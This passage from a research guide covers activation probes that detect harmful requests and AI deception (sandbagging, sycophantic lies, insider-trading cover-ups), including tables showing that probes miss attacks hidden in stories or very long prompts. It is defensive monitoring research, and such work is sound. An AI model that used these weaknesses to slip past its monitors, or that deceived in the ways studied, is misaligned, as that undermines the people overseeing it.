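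| Method | Short prompts | Very long prompts | Several turns | Hidden in a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weighting of tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
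| Gemini 2.5 Flash asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe failed on long prompts because it averages over the whole prompt. A harmful request of 100 tokens makes up one part in 9,000 of a 900,000-token prompt, so it barely affects the average. Using the highest-scoring window instead fixed this without any long training examples, whereas training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. But no probe did well on attacks hidden in stories. These findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

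Both projects varied their training text widely and either removed misleading words or included harmless examples that contain them. This fits Checkervarty's finding that coverage matters more than quantity. Both also chose a property that a reader can judge from the text, such as whether a request seeks help with an attack. Lying is different because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model represents as true. This difference may explain as much of the projects' success as the training data does.

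### Three reasons for failure and how to tell them apart

| Reason | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The probe learned the wrong property | Edit realistic text so that only the suspected cue changes, then so that only the property changes | The score follows the cue |
| The model expresses the right property differently | Train one probe on artificial and realistic data together, then test it on a third source | The joint probe works on all three |
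| The labels mean something else in realistic text | Collect cases in which the two definitions disagree | The score follows the artificial dataset's definition |

Some probes learn the wrong property, such as evaluation-awareness probes that detect benchmark format. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports a similar problem in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the directions that deception probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training source. Restricting a probe to a few principal components of the training activations let it transfer almost as well as one trained on the test data. Those components are harder to find without test labels. Having a language model pick them by reading example texts closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging.

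High accuracy from a new probe trained only on the realistic data is weak evidence that the model represents the right property in a different form there. The probe can instead learn the dataset's own cues, such as the source of a sandbagging question. In Natarajan and colleagues' study, such probes had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. A new probe's failure is more informative because it suggests that the information is missing or not linearly readable, as in the experiments with typos.

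A joint probe, trained on several kinds of statement at once, is a better test. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics transferred well among these five kinds but failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the kinds, including sycophantic lies, detected these too. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that training on a mixture of tasks did not help with a new one. The two results are compatible because the successful joint probe was tested only on kinds it had been trained on. A direction that fits all of those kinds may not fit a new one. It might even be a sum of separate directions, one per kind, which is why the test in the table requires a third source.

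Comparing directions by their ordinary cosine can mislead here. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) reports that directions for correct answers on three question sets are nearly perpendicular in most of the five models tested. Yet in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, the cosine was near zero for most pairs of datasets, including pairs with a transfer AUROC of 0.99. A weighted version predicted transfer far better, explaining 98% of the variance instead of 56%:

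cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

Here w_A and w_B are the two probes' directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. The formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, so directions in which the activations hardly vary have little effect on the result. It can't replace a transfer test, though, because fitting the second probe requires labels from the new data.

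Further training can also change a representation, so a probe that worked on one version of a model needs to be retested on the next. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. For example, a model playing a press officer may be lying or playing a part. Hopkins and colleagues ran into this problem. When GPT-5 reviewed their labels, about 25% changed overall, and 46% changed in one of the sycophancy settings.

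Wrong labels limit the score any detector can reach. If a share e of the labels in each of two equal classes is wrong at random, a perfect detector has an expected AUROC of 1 − e, or 0.75 with 25% errors. Random errors can't fully explain the poor transfer in Hopkins and colleagues' study, since their detectors reached 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie. Labels that follow a different rule in each setting could also contribute.

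Finding out which definition a probe follows requires cases where the definitions give different answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* built some by telling the model to pretend to be dishonest and then supplying true and false statements. Because only the false statements obey the instruction, probes for factual truth and for following the instruction should rank the statements in opposite orders.

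### From a minimal set to realistic use

The stages below go from controlled data that is easy to produce to realistic data that is harder to produce. The researcher freezes the probe before each test and moves to the next stage only if the probe passes. The thresholds are suggestions, and fixing them in advance matters most.

1. **Minimal set.** Use a crossed design with held-out words and templates, like the 96 prompts of the running example. *Stop if* the probe does not beat its null baseline on new words, or if it reverses in any cell. There is then no general direction to carry over, and realistic data would only add ways to misread the failure.

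2. **Varied templates.** Add several wordings of the instruction or definition, several writers, and different formats, lengths and positions. Train on all kinds but one, test on the one left out, and rotate. *Stop if* the 95% interval for any left-out kind includes 0.5. The researcher can then narrow the claim to the kinds that transfer or write more kinds.

3. **Edited natural text.** Take real passages and make three versions of each: one with the property changed, one with a suspected cue changed, and one with a paraphrase of the same size. For the running example, a news report that calls some figures "accurate" could call them "inaccurate" instead. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, recommend building pairs from machine-generated text, because it is closer to what a model produces in use. Their advice concerns translation systems,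 but editing the studied model's own responses is a natural step towards the next stage. *Stop if* changing the property moves the score no further than the other two edits do.

4. **On-policy data.** Put the model in situations that give it a reason to show the behaviour, and in matched situations that don't. Two people label the responses from a written definition, without seeing the probe's scores. *Stop before scoring if* they disagree so often that even a perfect detector could not reach the AUROC the claim needs. Otherwise, use one part of the data to choose the layer, the instruction pair and the threshold, and use the rest once. *Stop if* the probe misses its target on that final part, even if another probe would have passed.

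Researchers also need to test how often a monitor raises false alarms on ordinary traffic. If it flags none of about 300 harmless conversations, they can say with 95% confidence that its false alarm rate is below 1%. If it flags any, they need a larger sample to show this.

When a probe fails on new material, adding some of that material to its training data often helps. In the high-stakes study, as few as 32 examples from the target setting improved the probes, and training on them together with the synthetic data worked better than training on them alone. But the source that exposed the failure is then part of the training data, so the next test has to use a different source.
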